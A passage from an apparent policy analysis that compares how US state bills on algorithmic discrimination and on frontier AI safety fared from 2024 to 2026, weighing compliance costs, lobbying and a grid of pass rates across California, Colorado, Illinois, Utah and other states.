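| Cities and counties | Possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a year |
| State agencies together | Possibly hundreds of millions a year |
| University of California hospitals | $42 million once, then about $24 million a year |
| State Controller | About $1.4 million a year for two years, then $761,000 |
| Department of Justice, for enforcement | Up to $2.5 million |
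| Civil Rights Department | About $2.2 million in the first year |
| Prisons | Nothing immediately |

These numbers, especially the largest, deserve some skepticism. They come from the agencies that would have had to do the work, and "possibly in the hundreds of millions" isn't really an estimate. The State Water Board assumed that the bill might cover its Excel workbooks. The prisons department expected no immediate cost because it doesn't consider any of its software to be an automated decision system, but it listed four risk-assessment and case-management tools that might well qualify. The Department of Finance noted that the bill might apply to an AI system it was testing to help write bill analyses. Some of the figures also include the cost of a right to opt out, which the summary of the September text no longer lists.

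Even so, the real cost to the public wouldn't have been small. SB 53, by contrast, gave a few state offices some extra work, a difference that has nothing to do with bias or catastrophe. No county, court or public hospital trains frontier models, so none of them had a reason to ask for changes.

The arguments against AB 1018 varied in quality. Credit unions pointed out that a right to appeal would force mortgage lenders to review applications by hand, which they hadn't regularly done for almost 30 years. They also said federal law already makes lenders explain a denial. A CalChamber-led coalition argued in a letter that civil rights laws already prohibit algorithmic discrimination, that many companies already assess their software, and that software can be less biased than the managers it replaces. All three claims may be true, but if many companies already do the assessments, the bill's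 main duty would have cost those companies less than the coalition implied in the rest of its letter.

The coalition had a stronger argument when it complained that there were too few qualified auditors and that they could charge what they liked. The Assembly privacy committee's staff responded in an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, reproduced on CalMatters' bill-tracking page, *AB 1018*. They agreed that audits can be costly, but noted that employers and other users were exempt if their systems affected fewer than 6,000 people in three years. They also conceded that appeals were a problem, since an employer often can't undo a decision once someone else has the job. Bauer-Kahan chairs the committee, so its staff had no obvious reason to concede this unless they thought it was true.

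Supporters, led by the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the advocacy group TechEquity Action, cited lending models that were twice as likely to turn down Black applicants as white applicants with the same finances, and health care software that underestimated how sick Black patients were. In the arguments above, opponents did not dispute these findings. The two sides disagreed over who should have to look for such disparities and who should pay for that work.

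### Newsom signs one bill and vetoes another

SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", did reach Newsom. Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, wrote it to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline people. According to the law firm Ogletree, it would also have required employers that used such systems in employment decisions to notify workers and job applicants in writing. Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53.

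This is the closest comparison in the record, because the same governor acted within one month on two AI bills that had both passed. The comparison is imperfect because SB 7 was mainly about keeping humans in charge of personnel decisions, and only partly about measures that would reveal bias.

Newsom said he shared the author's concern. But he objected that the bill put "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" and didn't directly address misuse, HR Dive reported. An employer that used a scheduling program might have had to notify its whole staff about it. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) notes that he also said forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency "partially covered" the subject, without saying how much. The coverage was partial because those rules wouldn't apply to a manager who reads a program's ranking before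 choosing.

CalChamber's *Legislative Year Ends with Strong Finish for Business* (2025) listed SB 7 among 29 bills it called "Cost Drivers". Only SB 7 passed with what CalChamber considered its worst provisions intact.

Newsom found the notice requirement too burdensome because it would have applied to so many employers, even though a notice is about the lightest duty a law can impose. Broad coverage seems to have been a problem in itself in California, unlike in Texas, where legislators were willing to cover nearly every company as long as they required little.

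Newsom vetoed another bill that day, SB 771, and his message deals more directly with discrimination. The bill would have made social media platforms liable when their algorithms relayed content that violated civil rights laws. In the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), Newsom calls the bill "premature" and says the state should first find out whether its existing civil rights laws can deal with violations committed "through algorithms". If those laws proved inadequate, he says, the state could strengthen them.

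When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He was willing to legislate on frontier AI before harm occurred, but on discrimination he wanted to see existing law fail first. The difference can be defended, because civil rights law has covered discrimination for decades, while no comparable body of law dealt with a model that helps someone build a weapon, and a state can't wait for mass deaths to test its statutes. But failures of existing civil rights law could take a long time to surface if job applicants don't know that software screened them. Newsom's veto of SB 771 is only indirect evidence of what he thought about hiring software, because that bill also raised questions about online speech that AB 1018 and SB 7 didn't.

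### 2026: the narrower workplace bill passes

McNerney then introduced SB 947, which kept the ban on relying solely on software to fire or discipline workers. California Employment Law Report's *2027's potential new employment laws are sitting on Governor Newsom's desk* (2026) describes it as a narrower version of the bill Newsom had vetoed over its notice requirements. It passed 53–14 in the Assembly and 28–10 in the Senate, according to McNerney's office.

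Suppose a warehouse's software scores packers on speed and selects the slowest 20 for dismissal. Under the rules that Tobey and colleagues describe, the company can't fire them based only on the scores. If a manager relies mainly on the scores, a person has to corroborate them, and the company must give each packer a notice when it tells them they are being fired. The company must also describe the data behind the decision to any packer who asks. It can't use the software to predict which packers will exercise their legal rights, such as joining a union, and punish them for it. If the score is only one of several considerations, the corroboration and notice rules don't seem to apply.

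As described, SB 947 doesn't require the company to check whether the software picks out women more often than men. Much like Colorado's replacement act, it regulates automated decisions without requiring companies to look for bias.

CalChamber still opposed it, complaining of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), but Newsom signed it on September 30.

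Both the bill and the politics changed between 2025 and 2026, and comparing two bills from the same author can't show which change made the difference. The second bill kept the central ban but had a smaller notice requirement. By 2026, Newsom was also nearer to an expected presidential campaign and had no further session in which to make it up to the unions. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that union leaders had presented him with nine AI bills and told him that his decisions would affect their support for a presidential run, and that he signed seven of them.

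### AB 1018 shrinks to Colorado's size, and still dies

Bauer-Kahan revived AB 1018 in August 2026 without most of the provisions that had drawn the strongest objections, even though the union SEIU had cosponsored the bill from the start. *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), an update from the Orange County Business Council, lists the changes. The revised bill no longer required developers to assess their systems or pay for audits, and mainly required them to supply instructions and technical information. Most of an employer's duties began only after an "adverse outcome", such as a rejection.

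The August 28 text limited the bill further. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and until 2030 he would usually have had to give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Employers with 25 or fewer staff didn't have to offer corrections or appeals. Health care providers were largely exempt, but they still had to give notice, and the exemption didn't cover decisions about jobs or discounted care. Lenders could use the notices they already sent under federal law if these contained the required information. The text also excluded spreadsheets by name, which should have addressed the Water Board's concern.

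The bill's author had set out to expose biased hiring tools, but her last version included a new exception that would have mattered a good deal to the women in the résumé example. Employers wouldn't have had to explain a rejection if their software had sorted résumés by "bona fide occupational qualifications", and the exception would have covered many users of such hiring tools.

By then the bill closely resembled the law that Colorado had enacted in May. Both allowed 30 days for an explanation, had a single enforcer and ended the grace period in 2030. Colorado's legislators had passed theirs with little opposition. California's bill was ready for a Senate vote on August 30 but did not pass before the session ended the next day, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

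The best explanation is probably what law each state would have had without a new bill. In Colorado, the alternative was the stricter 2024 act, so a company that disliked regulation had good reason to back the replacement. In California, the alternative was no law, which opponents might still prefer to a bill they could tolerate. The Orange County group called the amendments "meaningful improvements" but went on opposing the bill because it would still create a state-specific set of duties and liabilities. The hospital association's tracker also still lists the bill as opposed, despite the exemption for health care.

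The bill also still included the $25,000 penalty, and it had already used its extra year, so 2026 was its last chance to pass. Either might have lost it votes in the Senate. Nobody recorded a public reason for the failure, and there may have been more than one.

### The same authors, different bills

Both authors had more success with AI bills that didn't regulate decisions about individuals. According to Office of Senator McNerney's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), Bauer-Kahan and McNerney's AB 1405 and SB 813 passed in 2026 while AB 1018 failed. The two bills set up a state-recognized system for independent AI audits. SB 813, which the office describes as voluntary, creates independent evaluations of AI safety risks. Newsom signed both bills.

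The legislature did not pass Bauer-Kahan's discrimination bill, which would have set compulsory rules for everyone who uses software to make decisions about people. It may have objected to those rules, but evidently not to Bauer-Kahan or to outside checks on AI. The comparison would be stronger if the audits in SB 813 were also compulsory.

SB 1248, another 2026 bill, dealt only with automated decisions by state agencies, so no business would have had to comply with it. It stopped in the Senate Appropriations Committee on May 14, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026). The committee had placed it on the suspense file, where it holds bills with significant costs to the state. Removing private companies from a bill can remove their opposition, but the government then has to comply with the bill and pay for it.

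The legislature passed SB 503. It requires developers and users of AI that supports clinical decisions to make reasonable efforts to identify systems with known or foreseeable risks of biased impacts, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. AB 1018 had lost this kind of duty to look for bias, but the same legislators accepted it for one part of one industry. They therefore seem to have objected to applying the duty to banks, landlords, employers, schools and counties all at once, rather than to the duty itself.

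### New York and Connecticut

New York offers a rougher comparison because Governor Kathy Hochul had to decide on only one of the two bills. The legislature passed the frontier bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Senator Kristen Gonzalez's New York AI Act (S1169), a much broader bill on automated decisions, has not become law. The comparison therefore shows only that legislators in a Democratic state moved one bill faster than the other. Hochul insisted on cutting back the RAISE Act before it took effect, and she would very likely have wanted cuts at least as deep to a bill that covered thousands of employers.

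In Connecticut, Senator James Maroney's SB 2 resembled Colorado's act. The Senate passed it in 2024 and a revised version in 2025. Both times, Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, threatened a veto, and the bill then failed to pass the House. Democrats controlled both chambers throughout, so partisan opposition does not explain the failures.

In 2026 Lamont signed SB 5, which kept disclosure requirements for AI in hiring but no longer included a duty of care requiring companies to guard against bias. The frontier part of the law, which protects whistleblowers, was also modest, since a company can comply by not retaliating against employees who report concerns. Lamont never had to consider a frontier bill with a duty of care, like SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, so Connecticut's experience doesn't show whether he would have accepted that burden more readily if it had fallen on five AI companies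 instead of every large employer in the state.

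## Did some discrimination rules survive, and did some frontier bills fail?

Illinois has passed both kinds of law almost without opposition. Its Senate voted 57–0 in 2024 for HB 3773, a law against discriminatory AI in employment that has been in force since January 2026, and its House voted 110–0 for the 2026 frontier law. Agencies in California and New Jersey have also adopted discrimination rules, and frontier bills failed in Utah, Michigan and Massachusetts. A bill's subject therefore can't fully explain whether it passed.

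### Illinois adds AI to its Human Rights Act

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*, the enacted text of HB 3773, adds a short passage to the state's general civil rights statute rather than setting up a new system of regulation. An employer now violates that statute if it uses AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" in hiring, promotion, discipline or firing. It also may not use zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group, and it must give notice that it uses AI for these decisions. The law covers every public employer and almost any business with at least one employee in Illinois for 20 weeks of the year.

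In the résumé example, a program passes 50% of the men and 30% of the women. Because the Illinois law uses the word "effect", that gap could put the employer in violation there even if nobody intended it, whereas a violation in Texas would require evidence of intent. The Illinois passage covers recruitment but protects "employees", though the law firm Seyfarth reads the notice duty as covering applicants too.

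HB 3773 doesn't require bias testing, so an employer could give every notice correctly without ever calculating the two pass rates. But workers can use the Human Rights Act's ordinary remedies, including lawsuits. Colorado's 2024 act and Illinois's frontier law both rule out private lawsuits.

The bill originally also covered lenders that use predictive software to judge creditworthiness, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3773* (2024). Lenders assessing more than 50 Illinois consumers a year would have needed procedures to stop race and zip code from counting against applicants. The House passed a version with the lending provisions 106–0, but a Senate committee split 6–3 on it. A Senate amendment then removed lenders and made the employment part stricter by adding the ban on discriminatory effects and the notice requirement. The committee backed the amendment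 9–0, the full Senate passed the bill unanimously, and the House accepted the changes 100–15.

Dropping lenders from the bill probably helped it in the Senate. The 15 House votes against it were more likely a response to the stricter rules for employers, but the official history doesn't record the reasons for either vote.

The legislature also left the hardest question, how much software the notice duty covers, to the Illinois Department of Human Rights. The department's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026) announced draft rules on May 15, 2026, that would have required notice whenever AI "influences or facilitates" an employment decision. The notice would have had to name the product and its vendor, the data it collects and the jobs it is used for, among other things. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that the department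 withdrew the draft on June 2, saying it needed to keep working with other state agencies. Illinois employers must still give notice, but no rule specifies when or in what form.

### Rules that needed no vote

California's legislature has never passed a general bill against algorithmic discrimination, but the state's Civil Rights Council has issued rules on it in employment under the existing employment discrimination law. The Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) says that the state's Office of Administrative Law approved the rules on June 27 and that they would take effect on October 1. They took effect less than three weeks after Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan postponed AB 1018, her much broader bill.

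The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) applies to private employers with at least five workers and to public employers of any size. It covers software that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, so software that ranks applicants is covered even if a recruiter reviews the rankings. It prohibits employers from using a system that discriminates, subject to any available defense. Employers must keep the system's data for four years, up from two for personnel records generally.

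Under the rules, evidence of anti-bias testing, "or the lack of evidence", is also relevant when someone sues. A court can consider the quality and recency of the testing, its results and the employer's response. If the women in the example sued, the court could count a failure to test the program against the employer. The employer might be in a worse position if it had tested the program, seen the 0.6 ratio and changed nothing.

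*California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, 2025), an alert from the law firm Littler, tells employers that California's rules "require anti-bias testing". The rules don't go that far, and the same alert later describes testing as neither necessary nor sufficient. But employers still have a strong incentive to test. Seyfarth's *Artificial Intelligence Legal Roundup* (2025) says the rules give people who bring discrimination claims an advantage in court.

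The California Civil Rights Council had proposed a tougher rule. Its *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2024) would have required an employer whose software had a disparate impact to prove that the software was job-related and necessary, and that no less discriminatory method would have worked as well. The final version of that general rule leaves the defenses to existing law and drops the draft's definition of disparate impact. The council also narrowed the data that employers must keep, which had included everything used to train the software. According to Waddell and colleagues, the council also removed a provision that would have made companies liable for aiding discrimination if they merely designed, advertised or sold the tools.

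The California Privacy Protection Agency has adopted separate rules on automated decision-making technology under the state's consumer privacy law. Businesses must comply from January 1, 2027. The rules cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but only at businesses large enough, or dealing in enough personal data, to fall under the privacy law. These businesses must give notice before using the technology, explain its use on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. An earlier draft also covered software that substantially helped a person decide, but the agency cut that part, so many résumé-ranking programs fall outside the final rules.

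New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted disparate-impact rules in December 2025 under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The rules cover employment, housing, lending and other fields, and apply to automated tools as they do to any other neutral practice. They are about as broad as Colorado's 2024 act, but they mostly explain a liability that businesses already had and don't require a yearly assessment of every system.

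All three sets of rules avoided floor votes and a governor's veto, an advantage over AB 1018. But agencies can make such rules only where an older statute gives them authority, and they can still retreat under criticism, as the California drafts and the withdrawn Illinois rules show.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City took a more direct approach earlier with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. The law applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions on hiring and promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor check the software for bias no more than a year before using it, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. In the résumé example, the employer would have to publish the 0.6 ratio, but the law wouldn't require it to close the gap or stop using the program.

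Few employers seem to have published audit reports or the required notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law, because the law lets each employer decide whether its software plays a large enough part in its decisions to be covered, and an outsider can't tell from a website whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

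Enforcement has been weak too. The city agency responsible relied mainly on complaints, and when it reviewed 32 companies it found one apparent violation. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17.

Banks have a much older duty to look for bias, and it appears to work better. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how lenders follow federal discrimination law. Every interviewee from a regulated lender described a dedicated fair-lending team, and nearly all believed they had to test their models. Methods varied, but lenders generally did their closest testing on the models that decide who gets a loan and at what price.

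The main reason was supervision. Bank examiners visit lenders routinely and can ask to see the tests even if nobody has complained, whereas the federal job-discrimination agency mostly waits for a worker to complain. Interviews with people who do the testing can't show how much discrimination it prevents, and some interviewees described pressure from competing business goals. Still, the comparison with Local Law 144 suggests that someone has to check whether companies are doing the tests. Black and colleagues found that recent proposals on algorithmic discrimination almost never provide for regular inspections.

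### Utah's frontier bill

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who once managed a team at Google, sponsored Utah's frontier bill, HB 286. The bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), has nearly the same thresholds as California's SB 53. It would have required a developer with at least $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk.

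Utah's bill would have required large developers to write a second plan, on child safety, if they ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. The plan would have had to explain how the developer dealt with the risk that the chatbot would cause a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Developers would have had to report such incidents within 15 days, the same deadline as for critical safety incidents.

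HB 286 was stricter than SB 53 on reporting in other ways. A developer would have had to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. Fines could have reached $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as in New York. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost the state about $208,000 a year. That is far less than the estimates for California's AB 1018.

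Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* reports that a Utah House committee approved HB 286 unanimously. On February 12, the White House sent the state Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda and gave no other reason. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the White House also pressed Fiefia to abandon the bill. Governor Spencer Cox, another Republican, objected to the interference, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

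Days after the memo, House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, which set it aside, and the House never took a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). The bill therefore never reached the Senate, and BillTrack50 lists it as not passed on March 6.

Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, blamed the memo in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). She wasn't neutral, but the sequence of events supports her. The bill had unanimous support in committee, and after it stalled, House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns. Some Utah Republicans had their own objections. State Senator Daniel McCay said he was skeptical of anyone "trying to scare society into regulations". Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign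 trail* (2026) reported in June that Fiefia had challenged McCay in that year's primary and won, so opposing the White House on this subject doesn't seem to have turned Republican voters against Fiefia.

Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts got less attention. Michigan's HB 4668, introduced in 2025, would have required the largest developers to publish safety protocols and hire outside auditors every year. It went to the House Judiciary Committee. Massachusetts's S 37 borrowed much of its approach from SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Neither has become law. Most bills in any legislature fail, so these two failures are weak evidence of how legislators view frontier risk.

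### Twenty bills in a grid

The grid below sorts the main state bills from 2024 to 2026 by subject and breadth. A discrimination bill counts as broad if it covers decisions in several areas, such as jobs, loans and housing, and narrow if it covers only employment. A frontier bill would count as broad if it regulated more than a small number of developers. The grid leaves out agency rules, the New York City law, bills limited to medicine or state agencies, and Connecticut's SB 5, which has provisions of both kinds.

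| | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| **Discrimination** | **3 of 9 became law:** Colorado SB 24-205 (since replaced), Colorado SB 26-189, Texas HB 149. **Failed:** Virginia HB 2094, Texas HB 1709, Connecticut's 2024 and 2025 bills, California AB 1018, New York S1169 | **2 of 4 became law:** Illinois HB 3773, California SB 947. **Failed:** California AB 2930, California SB 7 |
| **Frontier** | **No bills** | **3 of 7 became law:** California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315. **Failed:** California SB 1047, Utah HB 286, Michigan HB 4668, Massachusetts S 37 |

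Among the narrow bills, half of those on discrimination became law, compared with 43% of those on frontier AI, so subject made little difference. Among the discrimination bills, half of the narrow ones became law, compared with a third of the broad ones, or 25% without Colorado's first act. In the grid, breadth is therefore a better predictor of passage than subject, but only slightly.

Changing the classification or outcome of a single bill would shift these figures considerably. AB 2930 counts as narrow because its final version covered only employment, but it was broad for most of its life. Counting it as broad would raise the success rate of narrow discrimination bills from 50% to 67%. If it stayed in the narrow group and Newsom had vetoed SB 947, the rate would instead fall to 25%, below the rate for broad bills. Three of the four narrow discrimination bills come from California, so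 they reflect one legislature and one governor.

A bigger problem is that one cell is empty. No state considered a frontier bill that would have regulated thousands of companies, so nobody knows whether one would have failed as Virginia's bill did. The 20 bills are also not a random sample, because they are mostly ones that drew attention by passing or by failing in an interesting way.

Governors treated the groups of bills similarly. Of the eleven bills that reached them, they signed eight and vetoed three, one from each group: Virginia's HB 2094 and California's SB 7 and SB 1047. Most of the other bills that failed did so earlier, when a sponsor gave up or a legislature didn't finish its work.

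The grid also leaves out differences in what the bills required. Of the five discrimination bills that became law, only Colorado's first act required private companies to check for bias, and Colorado replaced it. Virginia's bill and the first Texas bill also required this, as did AB 1018 until its last month, and all three failed. Because the broad bills also tended to require more, breadth may have hurt their chances less than the grid suggests.

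Adding the three sets of agency rules would raise the success rates to 5 of 11 for broad discrimination measures and 3 of 5 for narrow ones. That comparison overstates the agencies' success, though, because it includes only rules they finished.

### What 386 bills can add

*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Brookings, covers a much larger sample of 386 bills from all 50 states, with data up to October 20, 2025. It sorts the bills differently, into three themes. Of the 114 bills on "responsible governance", mostly about how government itself is run, 38.6% had passed. The rate was 15.5% for bills on transparency and trust, and lower still for those on protecting individuals, which often depend on what counts as fair.

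The passage rates by theme give some support to the idea that a bill's subject affects whether it passes. But the themes don't separate discrimination laws from frontier laws, and the rates don't adjust for how much each bill requires. A bill that makes an agency write a report is easier to pass than one that regulates every employer in the state.

The study then asks which kinds of state fail to pass AI bills. It uses *qualitative comparative analysis*, a method that looks for combinations of conditions that tend to accompany an outcome. Denford and colleagues scored each state on six: income, success in reducing poverty, the skills of its workforce, its business environment, the governor's party and how its voters lean. They found four patterns that went with bills not passing:

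- a weak business environment, which was the strongest pattern;
- a workforce with relatively little advanced education or technical skill;
- high incomes together with voters who lean Democratic;
- a Democratic governor in a state whose voters lean Republican.

The third pattern describes California well, and the study suggests that powerful technology companies in such states may slow bills down. That at least partly fits AB 1018. But California also enacted SB 53, and both bills faced the same governor, voters and industry. A method that scores whole states can't explain why one bill passed and another failed in the same state in the same month. Virginia also fits the patterns poorly. Its divided government in 2025 was the reverse of the fourth pattern, with a Republican governor vetoing a bill from a Democratic legislature.

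The study has other limits, some of which Denford and colleagues acknowledge. So few bills had clearly passed or failed that they modeled the factors associated with *not* passing, which under their method aren't simply the opposite of those associated with passing. "Not passed" also includes bills still pending, which made up 80% of those on transparency and trust. Their explanations for each pattern are largely speculation. The data end before New York signed the RAISE Act, before Colorado replaced its law, and before Utah's frontier bill was introduced.

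In earlier work, the team found that employment was the only area in which a significant percentage of bills had become law. Those bills probably didn't all deal with bias, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that legislators won't regulate AI in ordinary business decisions. It is also consistent with what happened in Illinois, where HB 3773 passed after the Senate removed lenders from the bill.

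## Do compliance costs and lobbying explain the difference?

The University of California opposed AB 1018, California's 2025 discrimination bill, and registered in support of SB 53, the frontier AI bill that passed that year. AB 1018 would probably have cost the university's hospitals tens of millions of dollars a year. SB 53 imposed no duties on the university and, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, included plans for a public computing cluster that the university would host if possible.

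Compliance costs are the simplest explanation for why frontier laws did better. Discrimination laws apply to every employer, bank, hospital and landlord that uses AI in covered decisions, and often to public agencies, while frontier laws apply to only a handful of developers. Most organizations therefore have no reason to oppose a frontier law, which explains fairly well why discrimination laws drew more opponents. Lobbying alone explains less of the difference, because many of the same trade groups fought both kinds of bill.

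### Few payers or many

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. If a few companies pay for something that helps everyone a little, the companies will fight hard and the public will barely notice. Wilson thought such a law usually needs a skilled advocate, often helped by a scandal, to get people to care. If both costs and benefits are spread widely, nobody has much reason to organize, and the outcome depends more on whether people think the policy is a good idea.

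In California in 2025, more than 70 organizations opposed AB 1018, the discrimination bill, while nine opposed SB 53, the frontier bill, or demanded changes to it. If a law is hard to pass when few pay for it and many benefit, SB 53 should have met more organized resistance than AB 1018, whose costs and benefits are both widely spread.

Wilson's scheme probably fails here because the many groups facing compliance costs were already organized. Hospitals, bankers and local businesses had associations with lobbyists in the capitol, and those lobbyists could take on one more bill at little extra expense. The cost to each business also wasn't trivial.

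Wilson's scheme fits SB 1047, the stricter frontier bill of 2024, much better. The companies likely to bear its costs vocally opposed it, and its author, Senator Scott Wiener, is a good example of the kind of advocate Wilson describes. By the time SB 53 passed, legislators had removed most of the provisions those companies opposed.

### A retailer and an AI developer

The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) has made the most useful official count of businesses that a broad rule on decision software might reach. It estimated that its draft rules would cover 52,326 businesses and cost them $3.5 billion in the first year (about $67,000 per business), then an average of $1 billion a year (about $19,000 per business). The draft also dealt with cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, so some of these businesses don't use software to make decisions about people, and much of the cost has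 nothing to do with bias.

Colorado has about 15% of California's population, so similar rules there might cover roughly 8,000 businesses. This guess is based only on population, and no agency has endorsed it. Colorado's 2024 act had no revenue threshold, which would raise the number. But according to Plural Policy's *SB24-205*, the act treated many banks and insurers as already compliant, which would lower it.

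OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI almost certainly count as large frontier developers under the frontier laws. There may be a few others, but the total is probably below ten, though this is also an estimate. On these figures, California's privacy rules would cover more than 5,000 businesses for every large frontier developer.

Suppose a Colorado retailer with 500 employees and $50 million in revenue uses a program to rank job applicants, and a California AI developer has $2 billion in revenue. Colorado's maximum fine is $20,000 per violation, according to the fiscal note in the Colorado General Assembly's *SB 24-205* (2024).

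| | Retailer under Colorado's 2024 act | Developer under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | Reasonable care against discrimination | Follow its own published framework |
| Regular work | Risk program, yearly impact assessment, yearly check for bias | Yearly review of the framework, a report with each new model, quarterly summaries of internal risk |
| Duties to individuals | Notices to applicants; explanations, corrections and appeals for those rejected | Whistleblower protection for some employees |
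| Reports to the state | Discrimination, within 90 days | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days |
| Maximum fine per violation | $20,000, or 0.04% of revenue | $1 million, or 0.05% of revenue |

The two fines are almost the same share of revenue, but the retailer can commit far more violations because it has obligations to every applicant. If it failed to notify 2,000 applicants and a court counted each as a separate violation, the maximum would be $40 million, or 80% of its revenue. The developer would need 1,600 violations to owe the same share, though no court is likely to impose a fine that large.

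The developer's regular compliance work may well cost more than the retailer's. But the developer already employs people who test models for danger, while the retailer may have nobody who knows how to test software for bias.

### Colorado's lobbyists

Colorado legislators introduced the 2024 act on April 10 and finished passing it on May 8, so businesses had four weeks to react. Most businesses that took a position asked for changes rather than opposing the bill outright. The Colorado General Assembly's lobbying record lists Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, the state's hospital and bankers' associations and two airlines as seeking amendments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and several local chambers opposed the bill. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic registered a position.

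Only one organization, Consumer Reports, registered in support of the bill, and even its announcement, *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill*, called it "a step in the right direction" that would need aggressive enforcement. The state AFL-CIO, a Teamsters local and a teachers' union opposed the bill at first, then softened their positions in early May. They may have thought it too weak, since SecurityWeek reported that month that unions worried about letting companies oversee themselves.

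By the special session of August 2025, many more businesses had noticed the act. More than 100 companies and organizations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to shape the proposed rewrite, according to an Axios Denver count quoted in Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. The mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora asked legislators to stop the act from taking effect, citing lost jobs and millions of dollars in costs (Colorado Politics' *Pause new law on artificial intelligence, Colorado mayors urge lawmakers* (2025)). On the other side, the AFL-CIO and the ACLU of Colorado now registered in support of the rewrite, according to Plural Policy.

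During Colorado's special session, negotiators reached a tentative deal on changes to the state's AI law on a Sunday night, but it collapsed on Monday. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025) reports that the main dispute was over how far developers and deployers should be liable for discrimination. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the lead sponsor and one of the negotiators, said that business, labor, educators and consumer advocates had come together, but that "big tech" rejected the liability. This is one side's account. KUNC's *Democrats are finalizing deal on tweaks to Colorado's first-in-the-nation law regulating AI* (2025) reports that representatives of the largest technology companies said the others had cut them out of the talks.

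If Rodriguez is right, most businesses facing costs under Colorado's act were ready to compromise, but a few large ones weren't. Wilson would have expected this split, and it is evidence against the idea that the act failed only because it covered so many businesses.

Nobody who testified at the Senate committee hearing on the 2026 replacement opposed it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). The hospital association, the Colorado Technology Association and the ACLU supported it. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce wanted amendments, and so did Consumer Reports, the only registered supporter of the original act. The replacement dropped the duty of care and the yearly assessments but still covered thousands of employers, which suggests that businesses cared more about those requirements than about how many businesses the law covered.

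Business groups also did well in Colorado generally. Axios (2026) reported that the Colorado Chamber said it had defeated 13 of the 15 bills it opposed in the 2026 session. Those bills covered labor, taxes and many other subjects, so the AI act's fate partly reflects a good year for business rather than something specific to AI discrimination.

### The same opponents, on frontier bills

SB 1047 passed the California Senate 32–1 in May 2024, before most of the industry had mobilized. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator then campaigned against the bill, along with much of big tech and open-source organizations. Opponents said that its vague language would leave developers liable for what customers did with their models. They also objected to the yearly audits and the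 requirement to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

Wiener replied that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe followed a developer's failure to carry out its safety evaluation or reduce the risk. Such lawsuits would have been rare, but even one could be ruinous, and a company can't easily budget for it.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act met similar resistance. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter from eight organizations and one policy expert, objected to yearly audits and to liability for misuse by third parties. The signers included the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which also opposed SB 53 or sought changes to it. CCIA had also registered its opposition to Colorado's 2024 act, a week after the governor signed it.

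According to the letter, the bill would hurt New York's more than 2,000 AI startups. Few of them could have been regulated directly, because the version the legislature passed covered only very expensive models and models derived from them. The letter's point about audits is stronger, though Illinois later required audits with almost no opposition.

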